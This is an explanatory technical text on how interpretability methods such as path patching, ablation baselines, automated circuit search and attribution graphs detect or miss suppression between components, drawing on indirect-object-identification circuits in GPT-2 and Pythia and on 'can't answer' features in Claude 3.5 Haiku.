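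Removing the heads gives similar results. Wang and colleagues kept only the 26 heads of their circuit, replaced the other heads' outputs with average values, and got a logit difference of about 3.1. Removing the four S-Inhibition Heads as well reduced it to 0.24. Restoring just one of the four raised it to between 0.43 (L7H3) and 1.01 (L8H10).

*Detection Without Suppression* (2026), which followed IOI through 15 training runs, reports an even larger role for S-Inhibition Heads. In its ablations, they eventually contribute 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as the Name Mover Heads. An effect can also change sign during training. Replacing activations at the second "John" with those from a prompt without a repeated name improved the logit difference by 0.94 while the models were still below chance, but worsened it by 4.13 after they had recovered. This fits Dahiya and Blondin's finding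 that copying comes before suppression.

### A measured change in attention

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, put numbers on the link between the S-Inhibition Heads and one Name Mover Head, L9H9. They split each head's OV matrix into 64 simple pieces, using the singular value decomposition. Each piece can write only along one line in the residual stream. They then scored how strongly each piece feeds the QK circuit of L9H9:

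score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖)

where W₁ is the piece that writes, W₂ is the matrix that reads, and ‖·‖ is the size of a matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Scores for whole heads were too noisy to pick out the known connections. Scores for pieces were much clearer, and one piece of L8H6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head. The score is never negative, so it can locate a connection without showing whether the connection suppresses anything.

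The researchers deleted the highest-scoring piece of one head at a time and ran the model on IOI sentences. They measured L9H9's attention to Mary minus its attention to the first "John", which is 1 if all attention goes to Mary and −1 if it all goes to John. This difference generally fell by 7–14%, though deleting L7H3's piece changed it little. These drops are modest, but each comes from deleting only one of 64 pieces in one of four heads.

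In a second experiment, Merullo and colleagues tested what the pieces encode by replacing a head's output with a vector along one piece's line and varying its length and sign. For a piece of L8H10, one direction turned L9H9's attention away from the first name in the sentence, and the opposite direction turned it away from the second, whether the first name was Mary or John. The piece therefore encodes position, which agrees with the larger position effect in the table above.

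### Query, key and value

An attention head reads the residual stream through its queries, keys and values, and an upstream component can suppress the head through any of them. A changed query affects the head's attention to every position. A changed key at one position affects attention to that position and, through the softmax, to the others. A changed value alters what the head copies but not its attention weights. Patching one input at a time shows which of them transmits the upstream component's influence.

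For the Name Mover Heads, Wang and colleagues patched only the queries. They reasoned that copying already explained the values, and that Mary's key, coming so early in the sentence, probably held little information about the task. The model's structure also gives a reason to expect the S-Inhibition Heads to act through the queries. They write at the last position, and information in these models never moves to an earlier one, so they cannot change the keys or values at the two names. They could still change the key at the last position and draw attention there, which patching only the queries does not rule out.

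Of the three inputs to the S-Inhibition Heads, the values mattered most, the keys had some effect, and the queries had no significant effect. Four heads acted through the values. L0H1 and L3H0 attend from the second "John" to the first, and L5H5 and L6H9 attend to the word after the first "John". L0H1 and L3H0 also acted through the keys, but with the opposite sign, so a single test of either head's total effect would combine the two effects and could understate both.

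Two earlier heads, L2H2 and L4H11, mark the word after the first "John" as following that name. This mark enters the keys of L5H5 and L6H9, so they attend to that word. The chain therefore runs through a key, then a value, then a query before a Name Mover Head writes to the logits.

GPT-2 medium uses both gating and direct suppression. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the analysis on this model in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They found inhibition heads that act on the queries of name-copying heads, as in the small model. They also found that head L19H1, the most important in their test of direct effects, attends only to the second mention of the repeated name and directly lowers that name's logit. Like the suppressing heads in the Pythia models, it helps the model give the correct answer.

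### Attribution without patching

Path patching requires new model runs for every connection. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, developed UNPACK, which needs only one run and no intervention. It treats both attention heads and MLPs as lookups that weight stored values by a selection score. For a head, the score is the match between query and key, and for an MLP it is the input to each neuron. Both are sums over earlier components, so UNPACK can calculate each earlier component's share.

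UNPACK measures the strength of a connection between two components as a spread or length, which cannot be negative. Only the credit it assigns to whole routes has a sign. To compute this credit, UNPACK starts from a logit or a logit difference, divides it among the components that contributed to it, and passes each share back through queries, keys and values until it reaches the input tokens.

On 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, UNPACK recovered the three links in the chain that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. Among the heads feeding the Name Mover Heads' queries, an S-Inhibition Head had a median rank of 1. For the S-Inhibition Heads' values, the two expected groups had median ranks of 1 and 2. For the last link, through keys, the median rank was 3. Each ranking covers only one input type, so the researcher has to know which one to look at, which Chen and colleagues list as a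 limitation.

The two methods also disagree about a head that detects repeated names. UNPACK gives it the top median rank among contributors to the queries of L5H5, L6H9 and similar heads, but Wang and colleagues found no significant effect there using path patching. A rank only orders the contributors, so the top one may still be too weak to matter. UNPACK also describes what went into a computation on one prompt, whereas patching measures what changes when that input is different.

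To look for suppression, Chen and colleagues decomposed the logit of John minus the logit of Mary and compared the credit at the two mentions of John. If the model only copied names, both mentions should support John. In GPT-2 small, the first mention received 22.2% of all positive credit and the second only 7.3%. In control sentences with three different names, the name in the second John's position received 23.9% towards predicting itself. So the second mention loses most of the support that copying would give it.

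The gap between the two mentions was also positive in all five Pythia models that the team tested.

| Pythia model | Credit at first "John" | Credit at second "John" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 26.2 | 1.5 | 24.7 |
| 410M | 48.8 | −18.1 | 66.9 |
| 1.4B | 41.3 | −39.6 | 80.9 |
| 2.8B | 35.1 | 3.4 | 31.7 |
| 6.9B | 33.9 | −29.3 | 63.2 |

In three of the models, the second "John" counts against predicting John, while in the 160M and 2.8B models it gives almost no support. The gap doesn't grow steadily with model size. A positive gap alone also doesn't show that any component pushes against predicting the name.

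The signed credits also depend on a correction that matters most where components oppose each other. If two components contribute 5 and −4.9 to a selection score, their sum is 0.1, so their shares would be 50 and −49, which would swamp everything else. UNPACK therefore keeps the size of the denominator to at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions. Here that minimum is 7.92, which gives shares of 0.63 and −0.62. This keeps the numbers stable, but almost all of the credit is lost at that step. On a test of ten prompts in GPT-2 small, the gap was −37.3 without the correction. It was positive at every nonzero multiplier tested and settled near 10 from 0.6 upwards.

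Chen and colleagues checked the connection strengths against ablations in the Pythia models. Within a layer, components with higher scores tended to do more damage when removed, with average rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.86 for connections to attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for connections to MLPs. This supports the unsigned strengths, but the evidence for the signed credits comes only from IOI.

### Too many routes and unnatural states

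Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the number of routes through a network grows exponentially with depth. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a route can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them, then pass through the MLP or skip it. This gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and nearly 10¹⁷ routes over 12 layers, before counting token positions. There are 28,512 direct connections between heads alone, counting each pair of heads in different layers once for each of the later head's three inputs.

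Working backwards from the output keeps the search small because researchers test only the inputs of components already known to matter. But this can miss strong gating, since a component that another completely suppresses contributes nothing on the clean prompt and may never be chosen as a receiver. It will show up only if the corrupted prompt removes the suppression.

Routes that cancel, as in erasure, are another problem. Patching either route alone changes the output, but patching both together barely changes it. A test of the pair would class both routes as unimportant. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues regard this result as correct for the prompts tested, since the routes cancel there, but it is of little use for finding out whether components oppose each other.

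Holding heads fixed also puts the model in a state it does not reach on its own. In run 3, the sender behaves as if no name were repeated, while the heads around it behave as if one were. Later components may respond to that mixture in ways they never would to a real sentence. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reduce the problem by using the same corrupted prompt for all patched routes. If three components normally have the same output and a later one averages them, patching each from a different corrupted prompt would give an average that no single prompt produces. Even with one corrupted prompt, the mixture of clean and corrupted values remains. In run 4, the later heads recompute and can make up for part of the change, so the measured drop may understate the route's importance.

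A result from path patching also holds only for the kind of prompt tested. Merullo and colleagues tested GPT-2 medium on a second task, in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and names the colour of one. The inhibition heads from IOI were active too, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of just the wrong ones. Patching them improved the logit difference by 1–3%, so they were slightly harmful. Intervening on four heads to make the circuit behave as it does on IOI raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%.

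## Ablation baselines and the sign of an effect

Ablating a component means replacing its output with another value, called the baseline. The path-patching experiments on IOI used the component's output on a prompt with unrelated names, while other studies use zero or an average. The component's effect is the model's normal output minus its output under ablation, so the choice of baseline can change the effect's sign as well as its size.

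### One head, three baselines

Suppose a head in the last layer adds 0.5 to the logit difference on one prompt, 1.2 on average over a large set of prompts, and −0.3 on a corrupted version of the prompt. If the normalisation divisor σ stays constant, the head's effect is its contribution minus the replacement's.

| Replacement | Its contribution | Effect of the head | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|---|
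| Zero | 0 | +0.5 | What the head adds on this prompt |
| Average over the data | 1.2 | −0.7 | Whether the head adds more or less here than usual |
| Output on the corrupted prompt | −0.3 | +0.8 | How much the head responds to the difference between the prompts |

All three numbers are correct. The head writes in favour of Mary, but less strongly than on most prompts, so its effect against the mean is negative. Anyone who saw only the −0.7 could mistake the head for a suppressor. Someone could also miss a real suppressor. A head that lowers the logit difference by 0.5 on every prompt has an effect of −0.5 against zero, but 0 against its mean or its output on any corrupted prompt.

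Zero is therefore the natural baseline for a claim that a head writes against a token, and direct logit attribution uses it implicitly. A claim that a head suppresses a name because the name is repeated requires a baseline from a corrupted prompt in which the name isn't repeated.

### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Most ablations use one of four replacements that don't depend on the prompt under study:

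- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses its output on a prompt drawn at random from that set.
- Optimal ablation uses the one fixed value that keeps the model's predictions closest, on average, to those of the intact model.

In the last-layer example, resample ablation also gives −0.7 on average, although a single draw could give either sign. Mean and resample ablation can disagree when a later component responds nonlinearly. In case 2 of the opening section, A suppresses B and the logit is max(0, 3 − 2A). Suppose A is 1 on this prompt, 0 on half of the reference prompts, and 3 on the other half.

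| Replacement for A | Logit after replacement | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Mean (1.5) | 0 | 1 − 0 = +1 |
| Random draw (0 or 3) | 3 or 0, on average 1.5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

Mean ablation makes A, which suppresses B, look as if it supports the token. A never takes the mean value, 1.5, on the reference prompts, and that value happens to turn B off completely.

Setting an activation to zero can be just as unnatural. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and they consider the mean slightly more principled. Later layers have learned to work with a component's usual output, so setting it to zero can disturb them even if the component has nothing to do with the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024)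 reports that a reduced model needed more components to keep its performance under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. Deletion removes the component's information about the prompt. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later components respond as if to a different prompt or receive contradictory signals. All four replacements above delete everything the component carried about the prompt, so any difference in damage between them comes from spoofing.

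Optimal ablation gives the lowest expected loss of the four. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the expected losses from fixed values, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best fixed value. Li and Janson find that value by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

They compared the methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, measuring how far each ablation moved the model's predictions from the intact model's. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component, most of the damage from the older methods came from spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of components was also the closest to the ranking from patching with a corrupted prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

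This measure has no sign, because removing a suppressor moves the predictions away from the intact model's, just as removing a promoter does. Inserting the optimal value and measuring the logit difference would give a sign, but it would still be relative to typical behaviour. In the last-layer example, if the loss is the squared error in the logit difference, the optimal value contributes 1.2, the same as the mean, and the effect is again −0.7.

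### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Patching between two prompts can go in either direction, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising and denoising. In noising, a researcher runs the model on the original prompt and replaces one component's output with its value from the corrupted prompt. This tests whether the behaviour needs the component's normal output. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts the component's value from the original prompt, which tests whether that value is enough to restore the behaviour.

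In the last-layer example, both directions give +0.8. The results can differ when components interact, which Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with logical AND and OR gates. This also applies to suppression. Suppose A and C can each silence a component that adds 3 to a logit, and both are active on the clean prompt and inactive on the corrupted one.

| | Either suppressor is enough | Both are necessary |
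|---|---|---|
| Logit, clean run | 0 | 0 |
| Logit, corrupted run | 3 | 3 |
| Effect of A, corrupting the clean run | 0 | −3 |
| Effect of A, restoring the corrupted run | −3 | 0 |

Corrupting misses suppressors that can stand in for each other, and restoring misses those that only work together, so each can find suppression that the other misses. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing models that score responses by human preference, corrupts the preferred response by default. It offers restoring as an alternative and recommends zero ablation only when there is no pair of prompts to compare.

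The corrupted prompt matters too, because patching can find only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023) demonstrated this in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* by restoring one head at a time in GPT-2 small on 500 IOI prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

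When they changed the second "John" to "Mary" and used the logit difference as the metric, they detected three of the four S-Inhibition Heads, both Negative Name Mover Heads and only one of the three Name Mover Heads. When they instead replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with unrelated names, they detected all three Name Mover Heads and both negative heads, but no S-Inhibition Heads. The second setup probably missed the S-Inhibition Heads because they could only steer attention between two names that the metric ignores. It found only heads that write to the logits and missed the gating that the first setup detected.

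A corruption can also put the model in a state where the measured effect has the wrong sign. One common method adds random noise to the encodings of key tokens. With noise on the second "John", restoring head L0H10 appeared to hurt performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps by detecting the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda found no negative effect when they changed the name instead. They suspect that the noise disrupts the head directly, because the head is in the first layer and reads the noisy encodings, and because its usual attention to the first "John" largely disappeared.

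The noise also made the Name Mover Heads, which normally attend mostly to "Mary", split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and the first "John" (0.21). Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' values recovered the full logit difference after a name swap, but only 49% of it after adding noise.

Noise isn't always misleading, and agreement between two different baselines is useful evidence. As the section on path patching described, the effect of the state at the second "John" changes sign during training. Dahiya and Blondin checked this in the 160M Pythia model by replacing the residual stream there with either one from a prompt without a repeated name or a random vector of the same length as the original.

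| | Change in logit difference, low point in training | Change, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement from another prompt | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Random replacement | +0.920 | −4.126 |

The results barely depend on the baseline, so the change of sign comes from training, and the improvement at the low point doesn't depend on the name in the other prompt. Without such a check, a patch might appear to remove a harmful signal when it actually inserts a competing name. Dahiya and Blondin therefore averaged over many names when they tested the copying heads.

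### Logit difference, probability and KL divergence

Zhang and Nanda also tested whether the choice of metric changes which heads a search finds. The table shows how many of the two Negative Name Mover Heads they detected.

| Corruption | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" changed to "Mary" | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Noise on the second "John" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
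| "Mary" and first "John" changed to other names | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise on "Mary" and the first "John" | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Probability as a metric can miss negative heads because it can't fall below zero. After the change in the first row, the model gives "Mary" an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a head that works against "Mary" can lower it by at most 0.03. L11H10 scored −0.022, which fell short of the detection threshold of −0.027. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names in the sentence, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005 and this metric detected neither negative head, while the logit difference still detected both. With noise on the second "John", the probability was 0.13, which was high enough to detect them.

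This limit applies only to restoring a corrupted run, the only direction that Zhang and Nanda tested. On clean prompts "Mary" has an average probability of 0.48, so replacing a negative head can raise it considerably. The size of the change still depends on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points.

The logit difference has no such floor, but a patch that breaks the model can raise it. A corrupted run often gives the wrong answer a high probability. A patch that makes the predictions more uniform lowers that answer's logit, so the logit difference rises as if the patch had restored the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the individual logits.

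Dahiya and Blondin also used a stricter metric, the correct name's logit minus the larger of the repeated name's logit and the logit of a name absent from the prompt. For the copying heads, the estimates had the same sign on this metric as on the logit difference, but the confidence interval excluded zero in only two of the four models.

KL divergence compares the whole output distribution, so it can reflect changes to words other than the two names. When restoring a corrupted run, Zhang and Nanda measured how much closer the output moved to the clean distribution, which can be negative. When a clean run is corrupted instead, the divergence from the clean output starts at zero and can only rise. For example, if a model gives two names a probability of 0.5 each, removing a component that adds 1 to the logit difference and removing one that subtracts 1 both give a divergence of 0.12, so the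 metric can't distinguish a promoter from a suppressor in this setting.

Changing only the metric can reverse the sign of an effect. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 small on prompts like "The war lasted from year 1745 to 17", where a sensible completion is a later year. When they added noise to the last two digits of the first year, head L6H1 had a negative effect on the logit difference and a positive effect on both probability and KL divergence. They considered the noise results on this task unreliable. When they replaced the digits with "01", L6H1 had no detectable effect on any metric. The copy-suppressing head L10H7 had a detectable negative effect, but only on KL divergence.

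### Negative heads in an automated search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that starts with every connection in the model and works backwards from the output. It replaces each connection's value with its value on a corrupted prompt, and permanently deletes the connection if the score worsens by less than a threshold.

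When the score is the logit difference, deleting a connection from a negative head raises it, so the connection always falls below the threshold. Conmy and colleagues never recovered the negative heads on IOI with this score. Some of the resulting circuits had a logit difference above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model on their prompts.

KL divergence penalizes overshooting, so the search can keep a negative head. But it did so only at very low thresholds, where it also kept many heads outside Wang and colleagues' circuit. At a higher threshold, the search found nine heads, all in the published circuit and none negative.

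Conmy and colleagues also measured how well the search separated connections in the published circuit from the rest, with a score of 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

| Task | Metric | Corrupted prompt | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| IOI | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.447 |
| Small transformer that computes a proportion | Squared error | 0.679 | 1.000 |
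| Small transformer that reverses a list | Squared error | 0.200 | 1.000 |

Neither baseline is best in every case. The last two models are tiny transformers compiled from known programs, and zero ablation recovered their circuits perfectly. For IOI, the score measures agreement with a circuit that people found by hand, and Conmy and colleagues caution that such circuits are likely to contain errors.

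They also tried two changes to the search that should keep negative components. One required the circuit to match the full model's logit difference, but this was unstable, with the difference ranging from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run. The other kept any connection whose removal changed the score by more than the threshold in either direction, but it performed even worse than the ordinary logit difference.

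Heimersheim and Nanda describe negative components as an unsolved problem for judging circuits. For example, if promoters add 6 to the logit difference and suppressors subtract 2.5, the model's total is 3.5. A circuit with promoters that add 3.5 and no suppressors would have the same total.

The absence of a head from the circuit found in one search is weak evidence in any case. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task. Repeated runs on the same type of input gave circuits with different connections that performed the same computation. They also note that the circuit a search recovers can depend on whether it uses zero, mean or resample ablation. Because repeated runs already differ, comparing these baselines requires several runs for each one.

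### A test for pairs of components

Ablating two components separately and together shows whether one changes the effect of the other. Let *f* be the logit, or any other metric. The interaction between A and B is

*I* = *f*(both) − *f*(A only) − *f*(B only) + *f*(neither)

Statisticians use this contrast in experiments with two treatments. If A and B each add a fixed amount to the logit, the interaction is zero. In the toy example, the interaction is 1 + 2 − 3 + 0 = 0 for the direct negative write and 1 − 0 − 3 + 0 = −2 for gating. The last column below shows a different example, in which two promoters can replace each other and the logit is min(3, 3A + 3B).

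| | A writes against the token | A holds B down | A and B are redundant promoters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, both present | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Logit, A only | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Logit, B only | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Logit, neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Effect of A with B present | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Effect of A with B absent | −2 | 0 | +3 |

A negative interaction alone does not establish inhibition, since redundant promoters also produce one. The last two rows distinguish the two cases. If A acts by suppressing B, its effect is negative when B is present and disappears when B is absent.

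The interaction also equals A's effect with B present minus A's effect with B absent. If A and B are the only components that differ between the clean and corrupted prompts, A's effect with B present is the effect of corrupting A in a clean run, and its effect with B absent is the effect of restoring A in a corrupted run. For the two suppressors in the earlier table, the interaction is 0 − (−3) = +3 when either one alone is enough, and −3 − 0 = −3 when both are necessary.

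The test depends on the baseline, just as a single ablation does. If A's replacement value in the gating case is 3 instead of 0, the logit with B present drops to 0, and the interaction becomes 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. The formula also treats A and B alike, so it can't show which one gates the other. The order of layers often settles that, since a later component can't affect an earlier one on the same pass. A nonzero interaction can also come from the normalisation divisor or from a third component that adjusts when A or B is ablated.

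Testing all pairs of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 10,296 double ablations for each prompt and baseline. In larger models it makes more sense to test only pairs that another method has identified, and then use path patching to check the route between them.

### What a claim of inhibition should specify

Readers can check a reported negative effect only if the report gives the replacement value and the prompts used to compute it. The term "mean ablation" is not enough, because an average over IOI sentences retains whatever those sentences have in common, while an average over web text does not. For a corrupted prompt, the report should give the exact change in wording. It should also state the direction of patching, the token position, and whether later components were recomputed or held fixed.

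A report should give both logits as well as their difference, and state the order of subtraction and any normalisation. For example, *reward-lens* can divide an effect by the model's original preference, so that a score of 1 means the patch removed the preference entirely. At the low point in the 160M Pythia model's training, the logit difference was −0.753, and replacing the state at the second "John" raised it to 0.200. The effect of the original state was therefore −0.953. Dividing by −0.753 gives +1.27, so a state that hurts the correct answer gets a positive score because it supports the model's wrong preference.

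## Negative edges in attribution graphs

Ablating pairs of components requires a researcher to choose in advance which components to test. An attribution graph instead connects the features active on a single prompt with signed edges, so inhibition can appear as a negative edge. By default, however, the graph leaves out inactive features, including any that other features have suppressed completely.

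### How an edge gets its value

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Ameisen and colleagues train to imitate the MLP layers has features that each read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For layer *ℓ*,

*a*(*ℓ*) = JumpReLU(W_enc(*ℓ*) · *x*(*ℓ*))

*ŷ*(*ℓ*) = Σ*ₖ* W_dec(*k* → *ℓ*) · *a*(*k*), for all layers *k* up to *ℓ*

where *x* is the residual stream, *a* the feature activations and *ŷ* the CLT's estimate of the MLP output. JumpReLU passes its input on if the input exceeds a threshold, and returns zero otherwise. Training minimises the error of the estimates plus a penalty on feature activity, so very few features are active at once. The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the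 figures are 30 million and 235.

When the largest CLT replaced the MLPs of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the CLT's errors back in as separate nodes. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors. The corrected model then has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on that prompt.

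An edge is the activation of its source times a weight. For source *s* and target *t*, that weight is

*w*(*s* → *t*) = Σ*ℓ* *d*(*s*, *ℓ*) · *J*(*ℓ*, *t*) · *e*(*t*)

Here *d*(*s*, *ℓ*) is the vector that *s* adds to the MLP output of layer *ℓ*, and *e*(*t*) is the vector that *t* uses to read the residual stream. The matrix *J*(*ℓ*, *t*) carries a vector from layer *ℓ* to *t*, through the residual stream and through heads with frozen attention. The sum runs from the layer of *s* to the last layer before *t*. A source with an activation of 2 and a weight of −1.5 has an edge of −3. The edges into *t* add up to its input.

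Activations are never negative, so an edge always has the sign of its weight. If only the residual stream connects two features, that sign is the same on every prompt. If attention heads also connect them, the sign can change between prompts, because the weight then sums contributions from several heads, and the prompt determines the size of each contribution.

### Basketball against football

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which it completed with "basketball" at 65% probability. The graph has two main paths. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at the name and activates features related to basketball, which have positive edges to the basketball logit and negative edges to the football logit.

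A negative edge to a logit means that the source feature directly lowers that logit. The graph therefore supports the claim that the basketball features lower the "football" logit, but not that they inhibit football features. Supporting the second claim would require a negative edge from a basketball feature to a football feature.

Suppressing the basketball features had a large effect on the model's output, which supports the positive edge to "basketball". The negative edge has to be tested separately, because the features could strongly affect one logit and barely affect the other.

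### Features that stay silent

Suppose a feature has a threshold of zero and receives +3 from the features that promote it, while a suppressor of varying strength acts on it.

| | No suppressor | Weak suppressor | Strong suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge from promoters | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Edge from suppressor | none | −2 | −4 |
| Input to the feature | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Activation | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| In the graph | Node, no negative edge | Node with a −2 edge | No node |

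An attribution graph shows a suppressor that weakens a feature but not one that turns it off completely, so the graph is biased towards partial inhibition. If the feature would have added 6 to a logit, a suppressor that turns it off removes all 6, and the graph doesn't show the loss.

The edge formula uses only the source's activation and a weight, so a researcher can calculate the +3 and the −4 for an inactive target as easily as for an active one. But tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, and it is hard to know which of them to examine.

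Ameisen and colleagues propose two ways to choose which inactive features to examine. The first compares two similar prompts and looks at features that are active on at least one of them. The second ablates active features and lists the inactive ones that switch on, which they describe as "one ablation away" from being active. Like any method that ablates one feature at a time, the second would miss a feature that two suppressors can each silence alone.

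### The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used paired prompts to find a silenced group of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. Batkin is an invented person, and the model apologised and said it had no record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

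The graph for the apology contains a group of "can't answer" features, which are typically active when the assistant says it lacks information or questions a user's premise. They receive direct positive input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, and from features for unfamiliar names. The model therefore appears to decline by default.

On the Jordan prompt, all of these "can't answer" features were inactive or less active than on the Batkin prompt. An ordinary graph for "Basketball" would have left out the inactive ones. Lindsey and colleagues instead traced the inputs of the "can't answer" features on the Jordan prompt and found that features representing known entities and questions with known answers inhibit them. Features related to Michael Jordan activate these inhibiting features.

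They tested the account by changing feature activations in the model itself. They also asked the model to name a paper by each of two researchers. It said it could not name one by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, but for the better-known Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he did not write.

| Question about | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Activate "known answer" features | The model names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
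| Michael Jordan | Inhibit "known answer" features | Sometimes an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan | Activate "unknown name" features | Not enough to make the model decline |
| Josh Batson | Activate "known answer" features | "Can't answer" features weaken and the model invents an answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | Strongly inhibit "known answer" and "known entity" features | "Can't answer" features strengthen and the model eventually declines |

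The Karpathy result suggests how some hallucinations arise. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active on that question, probably because the model recognised the name. They inhibited the "can't answer" features even though the model lacked the information to cite a paper.

The changes in output are good evidence that the "known answer" features affect whether the model answers. They are weaker evidence that the effect goes through the "can't answer" features, since the "known answer" features could also promote an answer directly. One could test this by activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question while holding the "can't answer" features at their original level. If the model still named a sport, at least part of the effect would be taking another route.

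Lindsey and colleagues also needed interventions that were large compared with the features' normal activations, and concluded that they had probably found only part of the mechanism. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists in some contexts and do not estimate how often the model uses it.

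### Where the sign gets lost

Even when the full graph includes inhibition, later steps of the analysis can discard its sign. A full graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. For each node, they take the absolute values of the incoming edges and scale them to sum to one. They calculate one node's influence on another by multiplying these scaled values along each path between them, then summing over all paths. By default they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

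If a feature receives +5 from one source and −4 from another, its net input is 1, but normalizing by absolute values gives the sources shares of 0.56 and 0.44. Pruning therefore tends to keep strong suppressors, unlike Conmy and colleagues' search with the logit difference. But a high influence score doesn't show whether a source promotes or suppresses, and a source with one path that adds 2 to a logit and another that subtracts 2 can score highly with no net effect. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative to absolute values, which would remove direct suppression from the ranking.

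Absolute values also limit what one of Ameisen and colleagues' main validation results shows. They ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the downstream features changed. The influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the size of these changes. Since neither quantity has a sign, reversing the sign of every edge would give the same correlation. The result supports claims about which features affect which, but doesn't test whether a negative edge inhibits its target. It also leaves out any target that was inactive to begin with, because each change is divided by the target's original activation.

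The problem is most severe for connections that should hold across prompts. If *s* and *t* are at the same position, the fixed part of their connection is the virtual weight *V*(*s*, *t*), the dot product of everything *s* writes before the layer of *t* with the vector that *t* reads. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost every pair has some nonzero weight, including pairs that never occur together in text. Ameisen and colleagues call these spurious weights interference. To filter them out, they multiply each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

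adjusted weight = *V*(*s*, *t*) · E[*a*(*s*) · *a*(*t*)] / E[*a*(*t*)]

where E is the average over a large sample of text. This works reasonably well for excitation, where an active source tends to come with an active target. Complete inhibition produces the opposite pattern. If *s* silences *t* whenever it is active, the product *a*(*s*) · *a*(*t*) is always zero, and a virtual weight of −5 gets an adjusted weight of 0. Two unrelated features get the same 0.

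Ameisen and colleagues found signs of this in a sample of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens, where large negative weights were much rarer among pairs that were ever active together than among all pairs. They acknowledge that some of the missing weights may be inhibition that prevents the two features from being active together. *t*'s input from its other sources could help separate the two explanations. If that input is often positive where *s* is active, *s* is suppressing *t*. If it is never positive there, *t* would have been inactive anyway and the weight has no effect on the model.

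### Steering and the direct edge

Researchers usually validate a graph by steering, which means changing a feature's activation in the original model and observing the effect. Ameisen and colleagues multiply the activation by a chosen factor, compute the resulting MLP outputs over a range of layers, and hold those outputs fixed. They then recompute the later layers but keep attention patterns at their original values.

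Under these conditions, a direct edge is almost certain to pass the test. The path from *s* to *t* is linear, so multiplying *s* by a factor *M* changes the input of *t* by (*M* − 1) times the edge weight. If the layers held fixed extend up to *t*'s layer, the measured change is guaranteed to match this prediction. In the strong suppressor example, setting the suppressor to zero must raise the target's input from −1 to 3. Observing that rise confirms the calculation but is little evidence that the model normally uses the link.

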